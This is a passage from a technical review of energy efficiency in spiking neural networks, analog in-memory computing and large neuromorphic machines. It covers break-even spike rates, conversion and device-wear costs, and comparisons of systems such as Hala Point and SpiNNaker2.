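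Leaving them out and dividing both sides by N · E_add gives a simple condition for the spiking network to use no more energy:

T · s ≤ k · (1 − γ)

Here k is the energy of a MAC divided by the energy of an addition. The left side is the average number of additions per input over the whole window, and the right side is the twin's work converted to additions of equal energy.

Yan and colleagues assume a sparsity of γ = 0.8 for the twin. Multiplying a weight by a 3-bit number means summing at most three shifted copies of the weight, which takes at most two additions. Adding the product to the running sum takes one more, so k = 3 is a reasonable value. With these values and T = 5, the condition becomes 5s ≤ 3 × 0.2, or s ≤ 12%.

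The 45-nanometre figures would set k = 5.1 and raise the limit to 20.4%. The spike rate in this example must lie between 4% and 20%, because only a fifth of the inputs are active and each of those fires between one and five times in five steps. Using 32-bit energies for 3-bit arithmetic therefore guarantees that the spiking network uses less energy in the calculation at every possible spike rate.

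The same two corrections would shrink the retinal decoder's 70-fold saving. If 80% of the ordinary network's activations were zero and the chip skipped them, the factor of 13.6 would fall to 2.7. If k were also 3, the total saving would be about 8-fold.

### The cost of moving a spike

Data movement changes the result much more than k does. Yan and colleagues assume that both networks run on similar chips in which each core stores its own weights. They use a figure of 3 pJ, published for Intel's first Loihi chip, for sending a spike and its address to a neighbouring core. A quantized network can stream its activations in a fixed order without addresses, and they measured the energy for this at 0.25 pJ per bit on their own 22-nanometre on-chip network. By these figures, moving a spike takes 12 times as much energy as moving an ordinary bit, and about 55 times as much as the addition it triggers.

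These two figures nearly determine the break-even spike rate. The conventional twin uses 0.75 pJ to send each activation as 3 bits, even when the activation is zero. For the same energy, the spiking network can send an average of a quarter of a spike per input, which is a spike rate of 5% over five time steps. The full model also counts arithmetic and weight reads, which raise the break-even rate to 5.7% with 4-bit weights, 4,096 inputs per neuron, and connected layers on neighbouring cores. At that rate, an active input can fire only 1.4 times on average in five steps.

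The spiking network's repeated weight reads have little effect on the break-even rate in this model, because each core keeps its weights in a small memory that takes little energy to read. If each read took 50% more or less energy, the break-even rate would stay between 5.4% and 6.1%. Some chips can also hold a weight beside the adder for all T steps, so they read it only once.

By contrast, Oh and Lee's model of Intel's Loihi 2, calibrated on one published measurement, estimates that reading a weight and adding it takes about 23 pJ, which would make weight reads the largest use of energy. If they were the only use of energy, and both networks skipped zeros and read a weight once per event, the spiking network would use no more energy than the conventional one when T · s ≤ 1 − γ. In the worked example, this limits the spike rate to at most 4%, which is also the lowest rate a five-step rate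 code allows, so the spiking network could at best match the conventional one.

| Costs counted (T = 5, sparsity 80%) | Break-even spike rate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 32-bit energies at 45 nanometres (k = 5.1) | 20.4%, above the possible maximum |
| Arithmetic, 3-bit activations (k = 3) | 12% |
| Arithmetic and data movement, Yan and colleagues' typical chip | 5.7% |
| Weight reads only, both networks skipping zeros | 4%, the possible minimum |

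With 8-bit weights, the limit tightens from about 30% at T = 1 to about 8% at T = 3. It tightens with longer windows because each added step can require one more spike in the spiking network, while the twin needs another bit only when T + 1 passes a power of two.

The 5.7% figure depends on the energies assumed for moving data. Raising or lowering them by half shifts it between 3.4% and 10.8%. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Matterhorn* that the 3 pJ figure for a spike dates from before Loihi was manufactured. Designers can also reduce the energy a spike takes. Yan and colleagues found that, across 12 versions of an image-recognition network, the spiking network would use less energy in all 12 if moving a spike took no more energy than moving an ordinary bit, in 11 if it took four times as much, and in only one at the assumed 12 times.

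Spiking networks used less energy in a simulation of more specialised chips. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) compares LoAS, an accelerator design for spiking networks, with SparTen, a design for ordinary ones. Both skip zeros in weights as well as activations. The spiking networks used 4.3 to 4.5 times less energy with 4 time steps and 2.6 to 2.7 times less with 16. LoAS needs less energy to move spikes and can reuse a weight across time steps, so a saving is consistent with Yan and colleagues' model, though this one is larger than any they found for rate coding. For chip design, the network that carries spikes across the chip matters more than the adders.

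### How often trained networks fire

Yan and colleagues also recorded how often the units of trained networks fired. They put these rates into their model, which calculates energy use rather than measuring it.

| Network and task | T | Spike rate | Spiking energy ÷ twin's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
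| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 8.5% | 1.97 |
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 5.9% | 1.07 |
| RepVGG, large images (ImageNet) | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

VGG16 at T = 5 closely matches the worked example, since its twin has a sparsity of 80.1%. Its spike rate of 7.1% is well under the 12% limit for arithmetic alone, so the spiking version would use less energy by the usual kind of estimate. But the rate is above the 5.7% limit, and in the full model the spiking version uses 41% more energy than its twin.

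Units in spiking transformers fire so often that sending an address with each spike takes more energy than sending one bit for every unit at every time step, whether or not it fired. The spiking network then sends T bits where its twin sends ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉, so the energy ratio is close to T ÷ ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉. This is 1.5 at T = 3 and 3.75 at T = 15, almost exactly the ratios in the table. A version of the language model Llama-2 with 7 billion weights had a ratio of 3.79 at T = 15. A spiking network run this way gains nothing from being event-driven, and its spikes are an inefficient way to encode numbers.

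Other trained networks also exceed the limit. *SpikeQ* (2026) reports mean firing rates of about 9% and 21% on two image-recognition benchmarks before compression, and estimates that memory accounts for 79% of the energy in both. Reducing the weights to 4 bits left the firing rate on the second benchmark almost unchanged but cut the estimated energy nearly sevenfold. Quantization, a standard technique for ordinary networks, can therefore save a spiking network more energy than lowering its firing rate.

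### Time steps as bits

The benchmark Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, built for spiking transformers found a different cost that the usual estimates omit, which is storing each neuron's state, typically a 32-bit number, at every time step. Over four time steps that means 128 bits of memory traffic per neuron, whereas a quantized neuron writes its output once in a few bits. They estimated the energy of three versions of a transformer with about 30 million weights:

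| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Quantized | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking version uses 29% less energy than the quantized one for arithmetic but 4% more in total. The 4% difference is too small to mean much, because the estimate still uses energy figures for 45-nanometre chips and leaves out the energy needed to read weights. The choice of baseline matters far more, since quantization alone saves slightly more than the 60% that the spiking version seems to save against the 32-bit transformer.

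An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), explained why the two kinds of network use similar amounts of energy. It showed that a spiking network running for T time steps does about the same work as a conventional network with T-bit activations. A conventional chip can multiply a weight by a T-bit number one bit at a time, adding the weight wherever the bit is 1 and skipping it wherever the bit is 0. A spiking chip does the same at each time step, adding the weight if there is a spike and skipping it if there isn't. The only difference is that each bit counts twice as much as the one before it, while all spikes count the same.

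This equivalence is based on the amount of arithmetic, whereas Yan and colleagues base theirs on the number of values a unit can represent. Considering both shows the weakness of rate coding. Five time steps require about as much arithmetic as five bits, but they can represent only six values, while five bits can represent 32.

Shen and colleagues proposed measuring a connection's computational demand by its "bit budget", the number of time steps multiplied by the bits per weight and the bits per spike. In tests on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, they found that the energy of a synaptic operation rose roughly in proportion to the bit budget. This supports their claim about arithmetic, but not about whole systems.

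### What the usual estimates leave out

Oh and Lee calculated what three published spiking transformers would use on a large system of Loihi 2 chips. For the Spike-driven Transformer, the estimate for one image grew as follows:

| Costs counted | Energy per image |
|---|---|
| As reported by its developers | 4.5 mJ |
| One addition for every spike at every connection | 8.5 mJ |
| With the chip's energy for each such event, including the weight read | 185 mJ |
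| With updates to neurons and messages between cores | 249 mJ |
| With static power, which a chip draws whether or not it computes | 353 mJ |

The final figure is 78 times the reported one, and the factors for the other two transformers are 42 and 30. Even with every assumption in the networks' favour, all three would need at least 10 times the reported energy. Before the corrections, the Spike-driven Transformer appeared to use less energy than another network, Spikingformer, but on the modelled chips it used more.

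Oh and Lee did not measure any chips themselves, and their simulator failed two of its checks. It often misjudged how long a time step takes when the chip's routers can hold only a few waiting messages. After calibration on one Loihi 2 program, it agreed well with a second but underestimated the power of a third by a factor of at least 11. Oh and Lee also did not estimate the energy use of ordinary networks, which have to read weights too, so a factor of 78 does not mean that the spiking transformer uses anywhere near 78 times as much energy as its ordinary twin.

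Energy estimates for spiking networks are often too high because researchers usually take firing rates from training software. In that software, a spike crosses from one layer to the next within a single time step. On Loihi, it arrives one step later, and a neuron that fires loses any charge above its threshold. Oh and Lee found that using rates from training software raised the estimated energy of one network for event-camera data by up to 80%.

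### Getting below the limit

Supporters of spiking chips can accept all of this and still argue that rate coding on ordinary images is the wrong test. They point to codes that need fewer spikes, inputs that are mostly silent, spikes that carry numbers, and chips that use almost no power while idle. Only the argument about silent inputs rests on a direct measured comparison.

A spiking chip can use less energy when its units spike less often. In time-to-first-spike coding, each unit fires at most once, and the timing of the spike represents the unit's value. When Yan and colleagues applied such a code to VGG16 in their model, the spiking network used less energy than its non-spiking counterpart in five of six cases on CIFAR-10 and two of six on the harder CIFAR-100.

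Transformers need a further change, because the standard code sends no spikes only for the lowest possible value, which is rare when activations can be negative. In *Matterhorn*, Yan and colleagues instead use no spikes to represent zero, the most common value. On the SST-2 sentiment task, with T = 16, this cut the estimated energy of one transformer block from 117.5 to 77.2 millijoules for a batch of 64 sentences, without changing the network's outputs. That was still 8% more than the 71.5 millijoules used by the quantized network they started from, which was equally accurate. Sending no spikes for values close to zero as well reduced the spiking network's energy to 48.3 millijoules, but accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.6%. All these energies come from a model rather than a chip, but the model includes a high energy for moving spikes, which makes the result more credible than one based on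 additions alone.

The loss of accuracy from using sparser spikes can be much larger. In *STEP*, Shen and colleagues encoded the input images by time to first spike, and the accuracy of one spiking transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 82.1%, though that network was not designed for this encoding.

A spiking chip can use less energy when its input is mostly silent. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the light it receives changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. *Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts the very sparse activity this data produces with the denser activity produced by converting ordinary frames into spikes.

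The fairest measured test is by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based optical flow on neuromorphic processor*. They trained an ordinary and a spiking network to estimate motion from event-camera data. Both networks had about 5% of their units active and ran on SENECA, a neuromorphic processor that can skip zeros for either kind. The spiking network used about three-quarters as much energy as the ordinary one. This saving is much smaller than the usual estimates because the ordinary network also benefited from sparsity and event-driven hardware.

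A spiking chip can save energy only if its hardware can skip work when neurons are not firing. *Benchmarking spiking neural networks across sensing modalities on edge devices* (2026) reports that spiking networks took 3.07 times as long as ordinary networks of the same architecture on event-sensor data, and needed more memory on every type of input because they had to store their states.

Theory also gives some support for using spiking chips on inputs that unfold over time. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) divides a network's energy by a measure of how finely it can partition its possible inputs. By that measure, ordinary networks are more efficient only under particular conditions, and longer sequences favour spiking networks if the ordinary network's depth stays fixed. But the analysis assumes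 that ordinary networks never skip zeros, and it uses theoretical upper limits on the number of partitions. When the researchers counted the partitions in small networks, the number grew considerably faster with width in ordinary networks than in spiking ones.

A graded spike carries a number, so a unit can send in one message what would otherwise take several time steps. Under the bit budget, one 4-bit spike requires as much arithmetic as four single-bit spikes, but it can represent 16 values instead of five, and the chip needs to send only one address. Loihi 2 supports graded spikes, and *Unsupervised Sparse Coding-based Spiking Neural Network for Real-time Spike Sorting* (2025) describes a network that used them on two of the chip's 128 cores, with power measured on the board. The reported computing times exclude the average of 117.5 milliseconds it took to get each signal into the chip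 and the result out. The experiment shows that graded spikes work, but it doesn't show that they save energy compared with a quantized network.

Graded spikes also weaken much of the original argument for spiking chips. The chip has to multiply again, and a network that sends multi-bit numbers only when they aren't zero is close to a quantized network on a chip that skips zeros. Any energy saving then comes from skipping work and keeping memory local, and ordinary networks can benefit from both.

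**Low idle power.** The break-even condition compares energy per inference, meaning one run of the network on one input. A sensor that waits for a rare event may spend most of its energy waiting. Its average power is

P = P_idle + f · E

where f is the number of inferences per second and E the energy of each. At one inference a minute and 1 millijoule per inference, computing averages 17 microwatts. A chip that idled at 1 milliwatt would use 60 times more energy waiting than computing, so the choice between spikes and ordinary numbers would hardly matter.

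This argument supports using any chip with low idle power, spiking or not, and an event-driven chip does not necessarily have low idle power. Oh and Lee cite published Loihi 2 measurements in which static power makes up 58% to 88% of the total, though they doubt that one of the reports covers the whole chip. A conventional chip can also switch off between inputs if a small circuit stays on to restart it. For a rarely used sensor, idle power and the energy needed to restart are therefore better guides to energy use than the spike rate.

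## Can analog memory devices do the computing more cheaply?

A digital spiking chip stores its weights near the circuits that do the arithmetic, but it still has to read each weight before using it. Analog in-memory computing avoids this step because the memory cells that hold the weights also do the multiplying. It doesn't require spikes, and most such chips run ordinary neural networks. The multiplication can take very little energy, but how much energy the whole chip saves depends on the circuits around the memory and on how much error the network can tolerate.

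### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

The memory is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance, the inverse of its resistance. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that reach the same column wire add up. The current leaving column j is therefore

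Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ · Gᵢⱼ

which is one element of the product of a vector and a matrix. For example, take inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and four conductances between 10 and 40 microsiemens (µS):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 40 µS gives 4 µA | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Current leaving the column | 6 µA | 8 µA |

Both sums appear at once, and a 64-by-64 grid would produce 64 sums of 64 products in a single step. A resistor can't have a negative conductance, so a chip can represent a signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. Subtracting column 2 from column 1 gives −2 µA, the correct result for a single column with weights of −20 and +20.

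The four resistors draw 2.2 microwatts. If the voltages stay on for 10 nanoseconds, each MAC uses 5.5 femtojoules, compared with 246 femtojoules for the simulated 8-bit digital MAC in the first section. These values are only illustrative, but the difference in energy is why the method is appealing.

Several kinds of memory can serve as the resistors, including flash, resistive memory (often called memristors) and phase-change memory, which stores a value in the structure of a material that can be glassy or crystalline. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these devices could also solve the capacity problem of chips that store all their weights on board. Ordinary on-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking, while the newer devices are denser and can be stacked in layers. The paper cites an estimate that a stacked analog machine could run some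 language models with up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of a GPU.

### The cost of conversion

The rest of the computer is digital, so a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) has to turn each input into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) has to turn each column's current back into a number. A grid with N rows and N columns does N² MACs with N conversions in and N out, which is one pair of conversions for every N MACs. With N = 64, each pair must use less than about 16 pJ for the grid to use less energy than digital MACs at 246 femtojoules each.

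Higher precision quickly uses up that allowance. When random noise limits precision, halving the error requires averaging four readings, so each extra bit takes four times the energy. A conversion that used 0.1 pJ at 4 bits would use 26 pJ at 8 bits. Büchel and colleagues also note that the power and area of analog circuits rise exponentially with precision.

A larger grid would spread each conversion over more MACs, but the voltage lost along its wires would make the result less accurate. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) limits its grids to 64 by 64 for this reason. At that size, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows would need 64 grids for each block of 64 columns. If the chip adds the partial results digitally, each final number requires 64 output conversions.

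Leroux and colleagues designed a circuit for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each new token with earlier ones. It needs two matrix products in a row. To avoid an ADC between them, the circuit turns the charge collected from each column of the first grid into a pulse of matching length, and sends that pulse straight into the second grid. A simple counter measures the final pulses. In a simulation of 28-nanometre circuits, one of the model's parallel attention units, called heads, used the following energy per token:

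| Part of the circuit | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grids and pulse circuits | 1.82 nJ | 30% |
| DACs | 0.33 nJ | 5% |
| Digital control and routing | 4.0 nJ | 65% |

Even with most of the conversion removed, ordinary digital circuits account for about two-thirds of the energy used. The head does 131,072 MACs per token, each using 14 femtojoules in the grids and 47 in total, with 4-bit inputs and 3-bit stored values. If the energy of a digital MAC is proportional to the product of the two bit widths, as the bit budget in the previous section suggests, the 246-femtojoule MAC would need about 46 femtojoules at that precision. This is close to the head's total of 47, but partly by luck, because the digital figure assumes a much newer manufacturing process. Still, the design's large energy saving comes mainly from not having to fetch the stored values, and much less from more efficient arithmetic.

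### Weights that are never exact

A chip sets a resistor to a target conductance by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it, but some error remains. In the example above, if the 40 µS resistor ended up at 42 µS, column 1 would carry 6.2 µA instead of 6, an error of 3%. Each reading adds noise, conductance changes with temperature, and in phase-change memory it also drifts downward over time. The errors differ from chip to chip, so a network tuned to one chip's errors can't simply be copied to another.

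Analog memory devices also have few distinguishable settings. *A Memristor Array That Holds 32 Stable States for Brain-Like Computing* (2026) describes one with 32 states, or 5 bits. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) that analog computers can compute exactly what digital ones can if the computation has to withstand small disturbances. Without that requirement, they might compute more, because a continuous quantity could in principle hold unlimited information.

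Büchel and colleagues tested whether language models can be trained to tolerate the errors. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to match the original's outputs on that text. During training, software added random noise to the copy's weights and clipped the largest ones. Clipping helped more than adding noise because it makes the remaining weights use more of the device's range, and larger conductances have less noise relative to their size.

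They then simulated the errors of a phase-change chip with 64 cores. For Phi-3-mini, a model with about 4 billion weights, the scores were as follows (GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems):

| Version of Phi-3-mini | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit digital | 70.0% | 79.9% |
| Original, with analog noise | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| Retrained, with analog noise | 66.2% | 71.4% |
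| Retrained, run as 4-bit digital | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Best digital 4-bit method tested | 67.6% | 74.8% |

Retraining recovers about half of the lost accuracy, leaving the analog model roughly as accurate as a 4-bit digital one. A fair energy comparison would therefore be with a 4-bit digital chip. The retrained model also does well on such a chip, so the training doesn't give analog hardware an advantage. Attention stayed digital in these tests, and no part of the model ran on an analog chip.

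Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, used real devices, a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips. The chips computed the products with fixed weight matrices, and digital hardware did everything else. The accuracy of Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on the math benchmark GSM8K. An ordinary language model like this one can't revise a token after producing it, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

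A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and fills it in over many rounds, leaving uncertain tokens until it has more context. Noise lowered the score of LLaDA-8B, a model of this type, only from 70.2% to 62.8% with 256 rounds, and from 74.1% to 71.2% with 512. But this tolerance comes partly from doing more computation, and doubling the rounds doubled the energy per answer from 1.6 to 3.2 joules.

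The chips are also still too noisy. Feng and colleagues provisionally accept a relative loss of 2%, and by that standard Llama-3 can tolerate a noise level of 0.03 and LLaDA 0.09. The chips operated at 0.15, five times the level Llama-3 can tolerate. Retraining of the kind Büchel and colleagues used might narrow the gap.

### Writing wears the devices out

For most layers of a network, a chip writes the weights once and then only reads them. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* points out that attention is different because its grids need repeated programming. For every token, the model adds two sets of numbers, called keys and values, to a store called the KV cache, which later tokens will use.

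The 32-state memristor survived 100,000 switching cycles. If that were its limit, a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens built from these devices would wear out in 12 days at 100 tokens a second, because each cell would be rewritten once every 1,024 tokens. Leroux and colleagues therefore use gain cells, which store each value as charge on a capacitor and can be rewritten quickly and often.

The drawback of these memory cells is that their charge leaks away. The simulated silicon cells have a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so at 100 tokens a second they would lose 86% of their charge between one token and the next. Leroux and colleagues assume a far faster machine, in which attention takes 65 nanoseconds per layer and the other parts of the model take no time. They acknowledge that a full model would be slower, and point to oxide-semiconductor cells, which hold their charge about 1,000 times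 longer.

They report that the design computes attention 100 times faster than Nvidia's H100 and with 70,000 times less energy. The analog figures come from a simulation, while the GPU figures are measurements. The workload was also only 12 attention heads, the number in one layer of GPT-2, which is tiny for a data-centre GPU. The reported ratio implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules per token on this workload. At the 3.44 pJ per bit given earlier for HBM3e, reading the same keys and values from memory as 16-bit numbers would take only 0.09 millijoules. That is 1,200 times what the analog design uses. If the GPU stored them in 3 bits, as the analog design does, the factor would be about 220.

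A factor of 220 would still be a large gain, and a GPU can't reduce it by batching more users together. Patel and Singh note that each user has a separate KV cache, so batching reduces the memory traffic per user for weights but not for attention. The analog circuit also seems accurate enough for small models. After retraining, a simulated GPT-2 with 124 million weights averaged 41.8% on language benchmarks, compared with 43.0% for the public version. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for the public version, although a digital model that Leroux and colleagues trained from scratch for the same number of steps did no better.

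Training rewrites every weight many times. According to Patel and Singh, Llama-3 learned from 15 trillion tokens. If each update used 4 million tokens, training would take 3.75 million updates, 37 times the number of cycles the memristor was tested for. The chip would also lose most of the tiny adjustments that training makes, because a device with 32 states can't change by less than 3% of its range.

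*Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog hardware could train networks 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than GPUs. Büchel and colleagues, several of whom build analog chips at IBM, now call the technology "rather unsuitable for training".

Adapting a finished model is more practical. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. They also reshape the inputs to the analog grids to reduce multiplication errors, which improved the adaptation of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights under noisy analog arithmetic. To avoid losing small updates, they collect them until the total is large enough to write to a device. The chip therefore rewrites few devices, and less often, which reduces wear.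 The original model must still be trained on conventional accelerators.

### A chip for one kind of equation

Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a much larger speed-up in *Science* in July 2026. Their phase-change chip, described in *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), completes one iteration of its task in 2.12 milliseconds. Using hardware measurements and simulations, they found it 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020.

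The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of a brain in three dimensions. The method, called a neural dynamical system, uses a neural network to calculate how a surface should change and then solves the resulting differential equation in small steps. After each step, the solver estimates its error and adjusts the size of the next one. Because each step depends on the one before, a GPU can't run all the steps in parallel. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that the new system finishes a reconstruction in less than half a second, which could be useful during surgery.

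The chip gets part of its speed from drift in the devices' conductance, which is normally a defect. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) explains that this drift is predictable within a certain period, so the devices' physics can replace calculations and memory accesses that digital circuits would otherwise repeat. A second set of devices holds the neural network's weights in a grid like the one above.

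Only the second part would be useful for a language model, because a language model doesn't solve an equation with adjustable steps. The 2.12 milliseconds are the time for one iteration of the solver and don't measure how quickly the chip could produce a token. The chip's memory arrays also cover just 0.28 square millimetres, far too little for a large model. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the chip is 4 to 36 times faster than chips specialised for the same kind of calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power. This comparison is more informative than the one in the title, and the result is strong for this task. The chip's advantage over the A100 is much larger partly because a general-purpose GPU is poorly suited to the task.

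### From the grid to the whole machine

A gain in one part of a computer is diluted by everything else the computer has to do. If a fraction a of the original energy goes to work that analog circuits can take over, and they do that work with g times less energy, the whole machine improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/g)

When GPT-2 serves one user with a full window of 1,024 tokens, it reads about 2.0 gigabits of weights and 0.3 gigabits of keys and values for each new token, assuming 16-bit numbers. Attention therefore accounts for 13% of the memory traffic. If memory traffic used all the energy, a circuit that eliminated attention's energy use would cut the whole machine's energy use by a factor of only 1.15. If 16 users shared each fetch of the weights, attention's share would rise to 71% and the reduction to a factor of 3.4, which is still far below 70,000.

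Moving the fixed weights into analog memory as well would increase a, and most of the remaining work would be digital control, conversion and data transfer between grids. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes a rough example, Mythic's M1076, a flash-based chip from 2020 that performs up to 25 trillion operations a second and typically draws 3 to 4 watts. If it reached its top speed at that power, it would perform 6 to 8 trillion operations a second per watt, somewhat more than the 4.5 trillion given earlier for Nvidia's B200.

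It is impressive that a chip made on a 40-nanometre process matches a current GPU, and the chip doesn't need a large batch to avoid fetching weights repeatedly. But it holds only 80 million weights, so Llama-3 8B would need 100 such chips, and moving data between them would use more energy. Digital chips that keep memory beside computation also avoid most of the fetching, without analog noise.

Some of the gain therefore remains in a complete device when the network is small, its weights rarely change and low precision is enough. For large language models, a whole-system gain is still a projection. Büchel and colleagues simulated the noise but did not measure energy on a chip, Leroux and colleagues simulated only attention, and Feng and colleagues measured real chips but did not compare their energy use with a GPU's.

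The outcome could well differ between data centres and low-power devices. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (Mehonic, Ielmini and colleagues, 2024) treats data-centre power use and running AI on a few milliwatts as separate challenges that may need different solutions. A voice-recognition chip can keep the same weights for years, whereas a data centre has to load new models and rewrite its KV caches constantly.

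## What has been built, and what is it good at?

The largest neuromorphic machines hold billions of simulated neurons and draw kilowatts, and researchers use them. The smallest draw about a milliwatt, and companies sell them for sensors. The clearest energy savings come from small networks that handle one input at a time, but the savings are smaller when compared with a good low-power conventional chip.

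### From under a milliwatt to kilowatts

In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a cabinet of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and called it the world's largest neuromorphic system. *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (TU Dresden, 2025) reports that the Dresden University of Technology switched on a machine with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips in April 2025. Kudithipudi and colleagues list SpiNNaker2 at 5.2 billion neurons. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) reports that Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab unveiled Darwin Monkey a few months later and also called it the world's largest.

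At the other extreme, SynSense's Speck puts an event camera and a spiking processor on one chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) cites measurements of Speck drawing 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in vision tasks.

The table gives each machine's capacity, which can be far more than anyone has used. Most figures come from the makers. The year is when the machine was launched or first fully described, and a dash marks a value that depends too much on the program to give as one number.

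| Machine | Maker, year | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | IBM, 2014 | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W | superseded by NorthPole, which has no spikes |
| Loihi 2, one chip | Intel, 2021 | 1 million | 120 million | about 1 W | research |
| Hala Point, 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | Intel, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | research |
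| Dresden machine, 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips | TU Dresden, 2025 | 5.2 billion | — | — | research; smaller systems on sale |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | Heidelberg University, 2022 | 512 | 131,072 | under 0.2 W | research |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 Darwin 3 chips | Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab, 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W | research |
| Speck | SynSense, 2023 | 330,000 | — | 0.7–15 mW | on sale |
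| Akida AKD1000 | BrainChip, 2021 | 1.2 million | 10 billion | about 1 W | on sale |
| Pulsar | Innatera, 2025 | — | — | under 1 mW | on sale |

"Neuron" means something different in almost every row of the table. BrainScaleS-2 has only 512, but each is an analog circuit that runs about 1,000 times faster than a living cell. SpiNNaker2 has no neuron circuits and simulates its neurons in software. The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* explains that each chip contains 152 small Arm processors, of the general family used in phones, and each board holds 48 chips. The Dresden machine has 5.2 billion neurons and 5.3 million processors, or about 1,000 neurons per processor, and a programmer who wanted more realistic neurons would have to simulate fewer.

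Sandia National Laboratories also has a SpiNNaker2 system. Sandia's *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* describes three frames with room for 18 boards each, or about 394,000 processors. SpiNNcloud (2025), the company that built the system, says it simulates 150 to 180 million neurons. At 1,000 neurons per processor, that would take less than half the processors the frames could hold.

### How close are they to a brain?

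The Dresden machine has room for about 6% as many neurons as the 86 billion in a human brain. Hala Point has 1.3% as many neurons as the brain, but its 128 billion synapses are 0.01% to 0.13% of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. It has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey has about 50, whereas the brain averages 1,200 to 12,000. These machines fall much further short of the brain in synapses, which hold most of what a network has learned, than in neurons.

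They are also far less efficient than the brain. At its maximum of 2,600 watts, Hala Point uses 2.3 microwatts per neuron, about 10,000 times as much as a 20-watt brain. Intel says the machine can run all its neurons at 20 times biological speed. At that speed, it would use about 500 times as much energy per neuron as the brain for the same amount of simulated time, and 5,000 to 50,000 times as much per synapse.

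Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to the number of neurons in an owl's brain. An owl can catch a mouse in the dark because evolution and experience have set the connections between its neurons. Hala Point has no useful connections until someone loads a network onto it, and what it can do depends on that network. Even among animals, neuron counts are a poor guide to ability. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, nearly all in the cerebellum.

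A group at Sandia put the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on Intel's Loihi platform (Hwang, Falcone and colleagues, 2026, *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare*). One Loihi 2 chip nominally has room for all of it. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Felix Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group needed 12 chips, because some of the fly's neurons have more connections than a core can easily store. The network used only about 1% of the neurons those chips can nominally hold. It ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and its advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. But nobody has shown that the simulated brain can do what a fly does.

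### Seeing and hearing

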